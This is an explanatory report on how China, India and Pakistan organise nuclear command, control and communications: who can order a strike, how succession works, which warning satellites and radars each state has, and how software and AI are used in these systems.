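# Nuclear command, control and communications in China, India and Pakistan, and the use of AI in them

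## What nuclear command, control and communications do

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are the people, sensors, networks and procedures that link those with the authority to order nuclear use to the weapons. A government uses them to learn that an attack may be under way, decide how to respond and send its order to missile crews, submarines and airbases. They also have to stop anyone else from sending such an order. China, India and Pakistan each run such a system and keep most of it secret.

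Most of the public vocabulary comes from the United States, which has published far more about its own system. The US Defense Department gives NC3 a double purpose, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes: to make authorised nuclear operations possible, and to prevent accidents, theft, loss of control and unauthorised use. The department also breaks the work into five functions. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, takes them from the department's 2022 review of nuclear policy:

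- detecting an attack, warning of it and working out what kind of attack it is;
- adaptive nuclear planning, which means revising strike options as a crisis changes;
- conferencing, so that the president can confer and decide;
- receiving and carrying out the president's orders;
- managing and directing the nuclear forces.

Nuclear states share no definition of NC3. Hayes (2021), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) in Asia-Pacific*, found no agreement on one even within individual states, and doubted that all of them use the term. Even the Americans are unsure where their own system ends. Hayes cites counts of 107 component systems in 2017 and as many as 160 in 2019, and the Congressional Research Service now gives an estimate of 250. Hayes argues that every nuclear state still performs the basic functions in some way. But after a workshop of fifty specialists, Hayes, Kampmark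 and colleagues (2019), in *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability*, described national systems as technically dissimilar, with no common standard of performance.

### One warning, step by step

Official documents and analysts such as Hays give a fairly good picture of what would happen in the United States if an infrared satellite detected a sudden, intense source of heat over a foreign missile field.

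Software compares the signal with the heat signatures of known missiles and raises an alert if it passes a preset threshold. The country may have only 15 to 30 minutes before an intercontinental missile arrives. It would have only a few minutes if the missile came from a nearby submarine or a neighbouring state.

Warning officers then look for the heat source on radar to try to establish whether it is a missile and where it is going. Computers project its trajectory, point of impact and time of arrival. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes analytical tools that check the track against intelligence databases to judge whether the alert is genuine. Context matters a lot at this point, because a single launch in a quiet week means something different from the same launch after the other side has spent days dispersing its mobile missiles.

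If the warning passes these checks, officers open a conference over secure lines. In an early session, they assess the sensor data. If the evidence of an attack grows stronger, they hold a missile attack conference to work out the response with the president, the defence secretary and senior commanders, and an execution conference to oversee the sending of any order. In 1979 an error with a training tape gave the North American Aerospace Defense Command a false warning of a Soviet attack. Officers held a threat assessment conference but did not go on to a missile attack conference.

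The American president may choose a strike option, choose none, or wait. A military aide carries the war plans in a briefcase, and the president proves his or her identity with codes from a card. If the president orders a strike, the command centre sends the order as a short encrypted message over several routes at once. One is very-low-frequency radio, which penetrates seawater and so reaches submerged submarines. Crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold, and two people must agree before either can act. Most American weapons also carry an electronic lock, the permissive action link, which opens only with the right code.

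Commanders can call off a missile launch until the missile leaves its silo or submarine, but they cannot recall it afterwards, as they can a bomber. A missile takes only minutes to fly between India and Pakistan. China, India and Pakistan differ in who takes part in the decision and which sensors inform it, but in all three the process runs from a warning to a decision to an order that must reach the crew.

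### Positive and negative control

Positive control means the measures that ensure weapons can be used when the legitimate authority orders it, and negative control means those that ensure nobody ever uses them by accident or without a legitimate order. American writers call the pair the always/never rule. Saltini and colleagues include hardened radio links, mobile command posts and bombers on alert among the measures for positive control. Their measures for negative control include locks, the rule that two people must act together, and the storage of warheads apart from missiles.

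Strengthening one kind of control can weaken the other. When warheads are stored apart from missiles, for example, a rogue officer or a garbled order can do little harm. But after a surprise attack, the survivors would have to bring the two together before they could retaliate, perhaps over damaged roads and without contact with the capital. Mating warheads to missiles in peacetime removes both the delay and the safeguard. Similarly, letting field commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital makes retaliation more certain, but it also gives more people the power to start a nuclear war.

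Kristensen and Korda (2026), in the *World nuclear forces* chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, judge that China still stores the vast majority of its warheads away from their launchers. Analysts have long assumed that India does the same, but India now puts some missiles in sealed canisters and occasionally sends a submarine on patrol. Kristensen and Korda infer from this that India may have begun to mate a few warheads with their launchers. A submarine on patrol has to carry its warheads with it, so negative control depends on locks, codes and crew discipline.

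Some measures involve no trade-off. A radio link that survives an attack helps genuine orders get through, including orders to stop.

### Warning errors and the timing of a reply

A false positive is a warning of an attack that is not happening. Sunlight reflecting into a satellite's sensor can cause one if the software classifies it as a missile plume. A false negative is a failure to warn of an attack that is happening. Gaps in radar coverage could contribute to one. According to Hays, the United States became more exposed to missiles from the south when it closed south-facing radars in Texas and Georgia. With a given set of sensors, engineers can usually reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. A lower alarm threshold, for example, catches fainter launches but also more reflections. Because real attacks are so rare, even a very accurate system may produce mostly false alarms.

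Adding a different kind of sensor helps more than refining the threshold. Dual phenomenology is the rule that two physically different kinds of sensor must each confirm an attack. A reflection may trigger a false alert from an infrared satellite, but it gives a radar no solid object to track. The radar's confirmation comes later than the satellite's alert, so waiting for it uses up some of the few minutes available. If an enemy has destroyed the radar, a strict reading of the rule would leave a real attack unconfirmed. A state with only one kind of sensor cannot apply the rule.

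The danger of a false positive depends on when a government plans to fire. No first use is a declared policy of using nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack. IMPRI's *India's Reported Deployment of 12 Nuclear Warheads* notes that India officially stated such a policy in 2003. India keeps an exception for chemical and biological attack. A state that makes this promise needs a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first strike. The usual example is a missile submarine hidden at sea, which could still fire after an enemy had destroyed every airfield and missile base on land, if an order reached it.

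Launch on warning means launching in reply to a detected attack before the incoming warheads explode. The case for it is strongest for missiles in silos, because an enemy knows where they are. Kristensen and Korda note that one missile with several independently aimed warheads can destroy the missiles in up to ten silos, so leaders may feel pressure to launch theirs before losing them. The Chinese term for a similar posture is "early warning counterstrike". A government that launches on a false warning will have struck first, whatever its declared policy. It can avoid this mistake by waiting to see whether any warheads explode before it launches.

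Nuclear and conventional forces are entangled when they share bases, missiles, sensors or networks, so that an attack on one may look like an attack on the other. China's DF-26, an intermediate-range missile, can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. In a conventional war, an enemy might bomb a DF-26 unit to protect its own ships or airfields and destroy nuclear weapons in the process. Commanders in Beijing would then have to guess whether the enemy had meant to destroy nuclear weapons.

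### The kinds of AI at issue

Hays traces automation in nuclear warning to an American air defence network of the 1950s, whose computers processed radar data and guided interceptions, and then to satellites of the 1970s that automatically picked out missile plumes from the background. Much of this older software is rule-based, meaning that people write down the conditions for an alert and the same input always gives the same output. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, note that missile warning still relies on such software to identify launches, and that human operators then validate the result. Planners have preferred rule-based software because they can follow and verify how it reaches its output, but it is weak at handling events that nobody wrote a rule for.

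Machine learning programs learn from examples. Engineers might give a program thousands of satellite images, some with missile launchers and some without, and the program adjusts its internal settings until it sorts them well. Machine learning can therefore classify images, radar tracks or underwater sounds without anyone writing rules for them. It also suits sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one assessment. Mishra and Reiner give the example of Pathfinder, which fuses data from more than 300 sensors for the North American Aerospace Defense Command. But military training data are limited, as Mishra and Reiner acknowledge, and nobody has data from a real nuclear missile attack, because there has never been one. Developers have to use tests, simulations and ordinary launches instead, and hope that a real attack would look similar.

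Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are trained on text and produce it. A staff officer could use one to summarise intelligence reports, translate an intercepted message, or set out options and the enemy's likely replies. In that last task the model would be a decision-support system, meaning software that sorts information, assesses a situation or proposes options for a human who decides. Newer systems, which developers call agents, can carry out a chain of such tasks with little supervision. Language models can also produce false statements in confident, well-organised prose. This makes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a particular worry with them, though it can affect users of older software too.

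AI used far from the launch order can still affect the outcome. Maintenance software may affect whether a radar works when it is needed. An image classifier that miscounts mobile launchers can lead analysts to believe that the other side is preparing to strike, before any missile has been launched. In both cases a human would still make the final decision, using information that software had helped to produce.

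It is uncertain how much of this is already happening. Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that AI contributes to the development and operation of many NC3 systems. They add that specialists assume it is used mainly for support work, such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, and not for targeting, advice during a crisis or launch authority. The assumption is reasonable, but it is about nuclear-armed states in general and is weak evidence of what China, India or Pakistan has installed.

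### The three arsenals and the evidence about them

Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026 China had about 620 nuclear warheads, India about 190 and Pakistan about 170. China's total had risen by about 20 in a year and India's had risen slightly, while Pakistan's seems to have stayed level. These forces are small compared with those of the United States and Russia, which together held around 83 per cent of the roughly 9,745 warheads in the world's military stockpiles.

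All three figures are outsiders' estimates. China has never disclosed the size of its arsenal, and official information on India and Pakistan is scarcer still. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) give three reasons for having more confidence in their Chinese numbers. The United States regularly publishes assessments of China's forces. Analysts study footage of the missiles China shows at parades. Chinese bases also increasingly follow standard layouts, so researchers who can recognise one on commercial satellite images have a good chance of recognising others.

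That evidence also has weaknesses. American officials rarely publish the proof behind their statements, and their institutions tend to assume the worst. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China might have more than 460 warheads by 2020, but in 2020 the Pentagon put the number in the low 200s. Kristensen and colleagues cannot reproduce the Pentagon's current figure of more than 600 from the forces they can observe unless they assign up to 160 warheads to newly built silos. Analysts also cite one another, so a single guess can appear to be several independent confirmations.

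Counting warheads is easier than describing command, because satellites can photograph silos but not the procedures their crews use to check orders. SIPRI's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* found that China and India have released little official information about the structure of their NC3. Most people who study these systems work outside them, and Hayes and colleagues accepted that their claims must be modest for that reason. The better evidence on China is therefore mostly about missiles and bases. Much of what outsiders say about who would give a launch order in China, India or Pakistan, and how it would be transmitted, is inference.

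## Who can order a nuclear strike in China, India and Pakistan

According to Hayes, NC3 requires that the commander be accountable under domestic and international law, and that those who handle the weapons be able to tell whether a command is authentic and legal. China, India and Pakistan have published very different amounts about who that commander is. Pakistan has an act of parliament, which it amended in August 2026. India has a cabinet statement about a page long, and China has a few sentences in its reports on arms control.

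The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *NC3 Decision Making* (2019), contrasts systems in which one person can order nuclear use with systems in which several people must take part. In the United States, the president can give the order without consulting anyone or getting anyone's agreement. That suits a country that expects only minutes of warning, but it offers little protection against a president who is unwell or has misread the situation. Requiring several people to agree gives more protection but takes longer, and an enemy might paralyse the system by killing or cutting off one person whose consent is required.

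In China, India and Pakistan, the authority to order a nuclear strike formally belongs to a body with several members. This protects against one person ordering a strike alone only to the extent that the other members are free to refuse, and official texts rarely show how free they are. In China one man dominates the body, in India nobody outside government knows its voting rule, and in Pakistan the army has often been stronger than the prime minister who chairs it.

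### China

China's fullest recent official account of its nuclear command is one paragraph in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' report to the treaty's 2026 review conference. According to the report, command of the nuclear force is "highly centralized" and ensures that the Central Military Commission's orders are strictly carried out. The force keeps a "moderate" level of alert in normal times. If China comes under nuclear threat, the commission orders a higher alert to prepare for a counterstrike, and if China is attacked with nuclear weapons, it will strike back. The paragraph names no individual and no body other than the commission, and it does not cover what would happen if the commission could not meet.

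The Central Military Commission is the Communist Party body that commands China's armed forces. According to MGR Online, a state commission exists alongside it. The two normally have the same members, though changes to the state commission can come later. For example, the party announced investigations of two generals in January 2026, but the legislature's standing committee did not remove them from the state commission until August.

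Article 93 of China's constitution puts the state commission in charge of the armed forces and gives its chairman overall responsibility for its work. The party calls this the chairman responsibility system. In law, an order of the commission is close to being an order of its chairman, rather than a decision reached by vote. Xi Jinping has chaired the party commission since 2012.

An order from the chairman of the Central Military Commission passes through few people before it reaches the missile force. Cunningham (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China*, traces this arrangement to 1967 regulations that placed the missile force under the commission's direct control, whereas the other services take their orders through regional commands. Cunningham found no published legal framework for nuclear command beyond these regulations, so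 the rest of the account of China's system relies on military textbooks, official histories and inference.

#### The claim that two bodies must agree

According to Cunningham, the top military leaders on the commission and the top political leaders on the Politburo Standing Committee must both authorise any alert or use of nuclear weapons. The Standing Committee is the party's seven-member innermost leadership. If this is right, China has a strong form of several-person system, in which military and political leaders can each block the other.

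The evidence for this claim is thin. Cunningham cites one page of a 2015 book on the party's thinking about military reform, from the publishing house of the army's Academy of Military Science. The book is a respectable source for what the party believes about itself, but it is not a regulation. The 2026 report to the treaty conference mentions only the commission. This omission does not refute the claim, since the party seldom describes its inner procedures to foreigners.

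A rule requiring both bodies to consent would have mattered more when different people led them. In the 1980s Deng Xiaoping chaired the commission but was not the party's general secretary. Between 2002 and 2004 Jiang Zemin chaired the commission while Hu Jintao led the party, so one could in principle have withheld consent from the other. Xi now heads both bodies, and no other member of the Standing Committee sits on the commission. The rule may oblige him to consult six civilian colleagues before raising the alert, which would be a limited check. But they, or the one general left on the commission, would have to revolt to block his decision.

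#### The commission after the purges

The commission that took office in October 2022 had seven members. Asia Society's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026) gives the dates when five of them fell from power.

| Member | Post | Fell |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Chairman | In office |
| Zhang Youxia | First vice chairman | January 2026 |
| He Weidong | Vice chairman | October 2025 |
| Li Shangfu | Defence minister | October 2023 |
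| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the Joint Staff Department | January 2026 |
| Miao Hua | Director of the Political Work Department | November 2024 |
| Zhang Shengmin | Head of discipline, vice chairman since October 2025 | In office |

CSIS's *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* gives a slightly different count of six purged members, because it includes Wei Fenghe, a former defence minister who had already left the commission. Wei was also the first commander of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles.

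The party has not refilled the seats, and a new commission is not due until autumn 2027. It promoted two more generals in July 2026, whom NPR's *China's military promotes 2 new generals after anti-corruption purge thins ranks* (2026) described as possible candidates. On 29 October 2026 the party raised Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, as ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reported. Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?* cites Neil Thomas of the Asia Society, who called it the first promotion to that body outside a party congress since 1994. Zhang did not join the Politburo's smaller Standing Committee, so Xi is still the only person who belongs to both of the bodies in Cunningham's account.

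The purges have not changed Xi's authority to give the order. They have probably had more effect on the advice he receives. Zhang Youxia was one of the few senior Chinese officers who had fought in a war, against Vietnam in 1979. Liu Zhenli ran the joint staff, and Cunningham expects a nuclear order to pass from the commission to its joint operations command centre before it reaches the Rocket Force. The commission now has no member from the joint staff. Xi can summon any officer and presumably would in a crisis, but an officer who has seen so many superiors purged for disloyalty or corruption has strong reasons to agree with him. Outsiders can only guess how candid Xi's military advisers are in private.

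The purges may also have made Xi more cautious about peacetime readiness. Kristensen and colleagues think China is unlikely to hand nuclear warheads over to the military under normal circumstances, because those purged include Rocket Force leaders. If they are right, distrust of the generals strengthens negative control and would slow a retaliatory strike.

#### If Xi were dead or out of reach

China has published no rule of nuclear succession, and Xi has named no political heir. Cunningham found no evidence that Chinese leaders have delegated authority down the chain of command in case an attack kills them. If Xi were killed, Zhang Shengmin would lead the commission by rank, while the surviving members of the Standing Committee would have political standing but no military post. A two-body rule would matter most then, because authority would again be split between different people, who would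 have to contact each other.

The one known alert of China's nuclear force raises doubts about who gives such orders. In October 1969, during a border conflict with the Soviet Union, Marshal Lin Biao put the whole army on alert and dispersed the country's leaders. Lin was Mao Zedong's chosen successor and was running military affairs, but Mao chaired the commission, and historians still dispute how far he had approved the order. Cunningham warns that reliable information about the nuclear side of the episode is scarce. John Lewis and Litai Xue, two historians of the Chinese army, maintain that Lin's order explicitly covered the missile force. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese specialist, points out that China's missiles could not then have reached a Soviet city. If Lewis and Xue are right, a deputy alerted the nuclear force only two years after the regulations had reserved control of it for the commission.

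### India

India's main public text on who can order a nuclear strike is a statement that the Cabinet Committee on Security, the prime minister's inner cabinet, released on 4 January 2003. It reserves the decision to retaliate for the civilian political leadership, acting through the Nuclear Command Authority, which consists of a Political Council and an Executive Council. The prime minister chairs the Political Council, which the statement calls "the sole body which can authorize the use of nuclear weapons". The national security adviser chairs the Executive Council, which supplies information and advice and carries out the Political Council's directives.

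At the same meeting the committee approved the appointment of a commander-in-chief for the Strategic Forces Command to "manage and administer" the strategic forces. It also approved alternate chains of command for retaliatory strikes "in all eventualities".

The statement does not list the members of either council. Analysts usually assume that the Political Council is the Cabinet Committee on Security under another name, so its members would be the prime minister and the ministers of defence, home affairs, finance and external affairs. They also assume that the Executive Council includes the service chiefs, the heads of the intelligence agencies and the leading nuclear and defence scientists.

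The statement also does not say how the Political Council decides, which matters more than the missing names. In August 1999, an official advisory board published a draft doctrine that placed the authority to release nuclear weapons "in the person of the Prime Minister of India, or the designated successor(s)". The 2003 statement replaced that one person with a council. Ministers may have wanted a real collective check, or they may only have been describing a nuclear decision in the ordinary language of cabinet government, in which the prime minister chooses the other ministers and can dismiss them.

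Politics would affect how freely those ministers could object. In January 2003 Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee led a coalition, and the defence minister, George Fernandes, came from an allied party whose votes the government needed. Vajpayee would have risked losing those votes if he had ignored an objection from Fernandes. After the 2024 election Narendra Modi also led a coalition, but all four of the senior ministers came from his own party. Under the same text, authority could therefore be nearly joint in one government and nearly personal in another.

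India has no statute on nuclear command like Pakistan's. Its cabinet can change an earlier cabinet decision in secret, so outsiders might not learn of the change. The constitution makes the president supreme commander of the armed forces, but the president acts on the cabinet's advice and has no independent say over nuclear use.

#### The military's part

Indian military officers advise on the use of nuclear weapons and carry out orders to use them. The 2003 statement does not give them a vote on the Political Council or a right to veto its decision, and successive governments have limited the armed forces' role in nuclear policy. For years their senior representative was the chairman of the Chiefs of Staff Committee, a post that went to the longest-serving of the three service chiefs. Some held it for only a few months before retiring.

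In December 2019 the government created a Chief of Defence Staff, who is the permanent chairman of that committee and military adviser to India's Nuclear Command Authority. The government specified that the chief would have no military command, including over the three service chiefs. The reform gave the prime minister a steadier source of military advice but did not add anyone to those who can authorise a strike. When the first chief, General Bipin Rawat, died in a helicopter crash in December 2021, the government left the post empty until the end of September 2022, which strongly suggests that a launch order does not need the chief's consent.

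#### Succession in India

India's constitution sets no automatic line of succession for prime ministers, so the president has to appoint a new one. When Jawaharlal Nehru died in 1964 and Lal Bahadur Shastri in 1966, the home minister, Gulzarilal Nanda, took over for about two weeks each time while the ruling party chose a leader. After bodyguards assassinated Indira Gandhi in 1984, Rajiv Gandhi took the oath the same day. Even that succession took hours, and the president would have to be alive and reachable to appoint anyone.

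The alternate chains of command presumably exist to fill this gap. The phrase could refer to a secret list of politicians who inherit the authority one after another, as the 1999 draft's "designated successor(s)" suggests, or to substitute commanders and headquarters that pass on an order only a politician may give. India probably needs both kinds of backup.

Keeping the list secret makes it harder for an enemy to kill everyone on it. But officers might then have to accept an order from a minister who was not publicly known to have that authority, and they would depend entirely on codes and prior instructions to confirm that the minister had it. India's promise not to strike first eases this problem somewhat, because a government that intends to retaliate only after an attack can take time to find out who is still alive.

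### Pakistan

General Pervez Musharraf, who seized power in October 1999, set up Pakistan's National Command Authority in February 2000 while heading both the government and the army. A 2007 ordinance made the president its chairman. In November 2009 President Asif Ali Zardari handed the chairmanship to the prime minister, and the National Command Authority Act of 2010 made the transfer permanent.

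The 2010 act gave the authority command and control over the development and use of nuclear weapons. Under the act, the authority had five civilian members (the prime minister and the ministers for foreign affairs, defence, finance and interior) and four officers (the three service chiefs and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee). The Strategic Plans Division, a largely military organisation, serves as the authority's secretariat and manages the arsenal from day to day.

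In *Op Sindoor shifted something in Pakistani nuclear command structure* (ThePrint, 2026), two analysts at the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, describe how a nuclear decision was meant to pass down Pakistan's chain of command. The Employment Control Committee of the National Command Authority made the main decisions. Orders and authorisation codes then went through the Strategic Plans Division to the services' strategic forces commands. Members decided by consensus, and if they divided evenly, the military in effect had the last word. The analysts also doubt that civilians ever had exclusive control, and few scholars of Pakistan would disagree.

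#### The 2025 amendment and the laws of 2026

In November 2025 Pakistan's parliament passed the 27th Amendment to the constitution, which abolished the chairmanship of the joint chiefs and created a Chief of Defence Forces. Whoever is chief of army staff, currently Field Marshal Asim Munir, also holds this new post. The amendment also created a Commander of the National Strategic Command, a four-star officer who oversees the strategic forces of all three services.

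Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif appointed General Aamer Raza to that last post on 24 July 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *PM promotes Gen Aamer Raza to four-star rank* (2026). Raza is a cavalry officer who had commanded the army corps in Lahore. The prime minister chooses the commander from among serving army generals for a three-year term, on the recommendation of the Chief of Defence Forces, according to The Quint's *General Aamer Raza's Appointment Signals a New Military Order in Pakistan*. Admirals and air marshals are not eligible, though the command includes naval and air force weapons.

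Pakistan's parliament changed ordinary law to match on 20 August 2026, when it passed a Defence Forces Act and amended the National Command Authority Act. The Defence Forces Act gives the Chief of Defence Forces "operational command and control of the Armed Forces", as quoted in Arab News' *Pakistan parliament gives chief of defense forces operational command over military*. It makes him the prime minister's principal military adviser and lets him dismiss or retain almost any member of the armed forces, except the service chiefs, whom the president appoints on the prime minister's advice.

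Raza commands Pakistan's strategic forces in the sense of running the headquarters that brings together the army, navy and air force strategic commands. The decision to use the weapons rests with Pakistan's National Command Authority under the prime minister, according to both Outlook India's *Asim Munir's Expanding Power In Pakistan* and The Quint.

ThePrint argued in April that command had passed from the National Command Authority to the National Strategic Command, giving the army sole authority over nuclear weapons. But in August parliament updated the National Command Authority's statute, which it would have had little reason to do if it had already displaced that body. This counts against ThePrint's claim as a description of the law, though the claim is harder to dismiss as a description of who holds power in practice.

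Munir's position is less clear than Raza's. The Defence Forces Act gives Munir, as Chief of Defence Forces, command of all the armed forces and oversight of joint matters with "strategic implications". Arab News mentions no exception for nuclear units. Read literally, this puts Raza under Munir for everything except the decision to use a nuclear weapon. Even if it is read more narrowly, Raza was appointed on Munir's recommendation.

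#### Whether a check has gone

Critics say the loss of the joint chiefs' chairman removes a restraint on the army chief. ThePrint calls the post a neutral bridge between the services and the civilians. Marcus Andreopoulos, in *For Pakistan's army, with greater power comes greater impunity*, describes the changes as part of one of the most sweeping expansions of military power in Pakistan's recent history. The amendment also gives a field marshal lifelong immunity from prosecution, which weakens the legal accountability that Hayes expects of a nuclear commander.

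Pakistan's government presents the changes as routine. The Prime Minister's Office called amending the command authority's statute "a necessary process" after the constitutional change, according to ETV Bharat's *Pakistan's National Assembly Passes 2 Bills Related To Military, Nuclear Command Structure* (2026). The law minister, Azam Nazeer Tarar, described the legislation as technical and said parliamentary leaders had been consulted. Supporters of the wider reform argue that a single line of command lets the services plan together and decide faster. Before the vote, The Quint reported that, according to people familiar with the drafting, the main purpose was to bring the old law into line with the new military offices.

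The prime minister still has the chair, which supports the government's case. The critics probably overstate how independent the abolished post of chairman was, since 15 of its 18 holders came from the army, as ThePrint itself reports. Still, the chairman was a second four-star officer with his own seat and direct access to the prime minister, while the new four-star officer depends on Munir's recommendation. If Munir now holds one seat in place of two, the military may even have lost a vote while the army chief gained influence over the remaining votes.

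Parliament did little to examine either view. The Express Tribune's *NA passes Defence Forces Act 2026, amendments to National Command Authority Act* (2026) reported that the cabinet approved the bills on the morning of 20 August and the National Assembly passed them the same day, after the opposition walked out. The Senate also approved them, according to News Makers' *Senate and National Assembly Approve Key Defence Bills for 2026* (2026). The Pakistan Peoples Party, though an ally of the government, objected to how ministers had brought the bills forward.

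#### If the prime minister cannot be reached

The most important of the technical changes may concern succession. The Quint expected the amended act to replace the abolished post of chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee with the Chief of Defence Forces, who is also the army chief, and thought him likely to become deputy chairman of Pakistan's National Command Authority. A deputy would normally preside when the authority's chairman, the prime minister, is dead or out of contact. If the act works that way, an attack that killed the prime minister would leave the army chief presiding when the authority was most likely to have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

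Pakistan has published no fuller list of successors. This is a serious omission because the army's headquarters is in Rawalpindi, next to Islamabad, so one attack could kill the prime minister, the other ministers and Munir together. Raza or the surviving service commanders would then control the forces, perhaps with no living civilian to authorise their use. Whether Pakistan has secretly delegated authority for that case is part of the question of how orders reach the weapons.

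### One person or several

Wellerstein's distinction depends partly on who can remove whom. Xi has removed most of the people who were supposed to share authority with him, which places China near the one-person model whatever the party's rules require. An Indian prime minister can dismiss ministers too, but the ministers' parties can bring down the government, and the army has never brought one down. India could fit the one-person model or not, depending on the cabinet at the time.

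In Pakistan, the army is stronger than the civilian leadership, the reverse of the usual relationship. The prime minister decides on the army chief's appointment, but army chiefs overthrew prime ministers in 1977 and 1999, the second time removing Shehbaz Sharif's brother Nawaz. A prime minister who wanted to use nuclear weapons against the army's wishes would need the cooperation of the officers who hold them, while an army chief who wanted to use them against the prime minister's wishes would face a legal barrier but perhaps no physical one. Pakistan thus has something like a several-person system, but the army has the most power in it despite having no legal claim to the final decision.

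The time available also affects how many people take part in the decision. Pakistan has never ruled out using nuclear weapons first, so its leaders could choose their moment and convene the full authority beforehand, as the military announced they would during the May 2025 fighting with India. If China adopts an early warning counterstrike, Xi might have ten minutes or less to decide and could not realistically assemble the other six members of the Standing Committee. Even if a rule required two bodies to agree, he could at most consult whichever members he could reach by telephone.

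## How each state would learn of an attack

How long leaders have to decide depends on how soon they learn that a missile is coming, and the curve of the Earth causes much of the delay. Radar beams travel in nearly straight lines, so a ground radar cannot detect a missile that is below its horizon. An antenna at a height of h₁ metres can detect a target at h₂ metres from at most about 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres away. If the antenna is ten metres up, it can detect an airliner at 12,000 metres from about 460 kilometres away, but a cruise missile flying 15 metres above flat ground from only about 29 kilometres. A ballistic missile launched 680 kilometres away has to climb about 26 kilometres before the same radar can detect it.

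An infrared satellite in geosynchronous orbit, 36,000 kilometres up, can see a missile's exhaust plume across most of the side of the Earth it faces. It sees the plume only while the engine burns, which is three to five minutes for an intercontinental missile and perhaps one minute for a short-range one. After that the warhead coasts through space, and radar is needed to predict where it will land. China appears to have both warning satellites and radars for this. India has the radars but no known warning satellites, and Pakistan relies mostly on radars designed to find aircraft.

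### China's satellites and radars

The best public figures on the speed of China's system come from the Pentagon's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, published in December 2025. According to the report, Chinese infrared satellites can "reportedly" detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and a command centre receives the alert within three to four minutes. The Pentagon does not explain where the figures come from, but they are plausible, since a missile takes about a minute to climb above the clouds.

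China describes its Tongxin Jishu Shiyan (TJS) satellites as tests of communications technology. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025), a study for an American nuclear weapons laboratory, lists three that analysts believe give early warning: TJS-2, TJS-5 and TJS-6. The Pentagon believes that China launched two more in 2024 and early 2025, from which Kristensen and colleagues infer a likely total of five. The Pentagon says only that the two newest satellites "likely" carry infrared sensors. Coverage is also uncertain. A satellite above China cannot see the American missile fields in Montana, so at least one would have to sit well to the east, over the Pacific, to watch them.

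President Vladimir Putin announced in October 2019 that Russia was helping China build a missile-attack warning system, but neither government has described what Russia supplied.

China's large phased-array radars are fixed in place and steer their beams electronically. Cheng places them at Korla in Xinjiang, near Pingliang in Gansu, in Huanan county in Heilongjiang, in Lin'an district in Zhejiang and in Yiyuan county in Shandong. Commercial satellite images show which way some of them face. At Yiyuan, China added an array after November 2019 that points north-east. It probably covers North and South Korea, most of Japan and parts of Russia, according to Defense News' *New Chinese radar looks towards Japan, satellite image shows* (2022). A Chinese military source confirmed to the *South China Morning Post* that the radar watches for miss ​threats from the Korean peninsula and Japan (Huang,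 *Chinese radar ‘is watching missile threats from Korean peninsula and Japan’*). EurAsian Times, a less reliable outlet, reports that the Korla radar covers India.

The same outlet reports that the Lin'an radar can detect a target with a radar cross-section of ten square metres from about 4,000 kilometres. Radar cross-section measures how large a target appears to radar, and a warhead's is far smaller. Detection range is proportional to the fourth root of the cross-section, so a published range means little without the target's size. If the outlet's figure is right, the same radar would detect a target of one square metre from about 2,200 kilometres and one of a tenth of a square metre from about 1,300.

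American intercontinental missiles would approach China over the Arctic, so the Huanan radar in the far north-east is especially important. The United States has warning radars in Greenland and Britain to detect missiles early. China has no known warning radars abroad, so its radars can't detect missiles until they come within range of sites on its own territory.

The Strategic Support Force ran the radars until April 2024, when China dissolved it and put its space units, now called the Aerospace Force, directly under the Central Military Commission. Joseph Wen, a Taiwanese analyst cited by EurAsian Times, identified the Heilongjiang station as belonging to the Aerospace Force. An alert therefore probably goes to the commission's joint operations command centre without passing through another service's headquarters, but no official Chinese source has described the route.

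China also has over-the-horizon radars, which bounce signals off the upper atmosphere to reach beyond the curve of the Earth. The Pentagon thinks they can probably detect ships and aircraft between the first and second island chains, roughly from Japan and the Philippines out to Guam. The Pentagon discusses these radars under conventional operations and does not list them among the sensors for a nuclear counterstrike. They may still matter to nuclear warning, because bombers and cruise missiles produce little heat and fly too low for other distant radars to detect. Chinese military writers mostly treat these threats as a matter for air defence, according to Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*.

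### China's early warning counterstrike

The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook for officers written at China's Academy of Military Science, describes an early warning counterstrike. In a passage that Cheng quotes, it says China could launch once it had truly ascertained that an enemy had fired nuclear missiles at it, and before those missiles exploded. The 2020 edition omits the term but still calls for a relatively high state of alert and a quick launch after an order. Cheng suspects that China wants the ability to launch early without committing itself to doing so.

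China's official statements are vaguer. Its November 2025 white paper on arms control refers to improving early warning, command and control, and rapid response. The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* points out that this falls short of confirming the Pentagon's claim that China is working towards an early warning counterstrike.

The main evidence for this claim is three new fields of missile silos in China's northern deserts. Kristensen and colleagues count 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. The Pentagon believes China has probably loaded more than 100 of them with solid-fuel missiles, which crews can fire quickly because they do not need fuelling first. The Pentagon also disclosed that in December 2024 China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as crews would have to do in a counterstrike.

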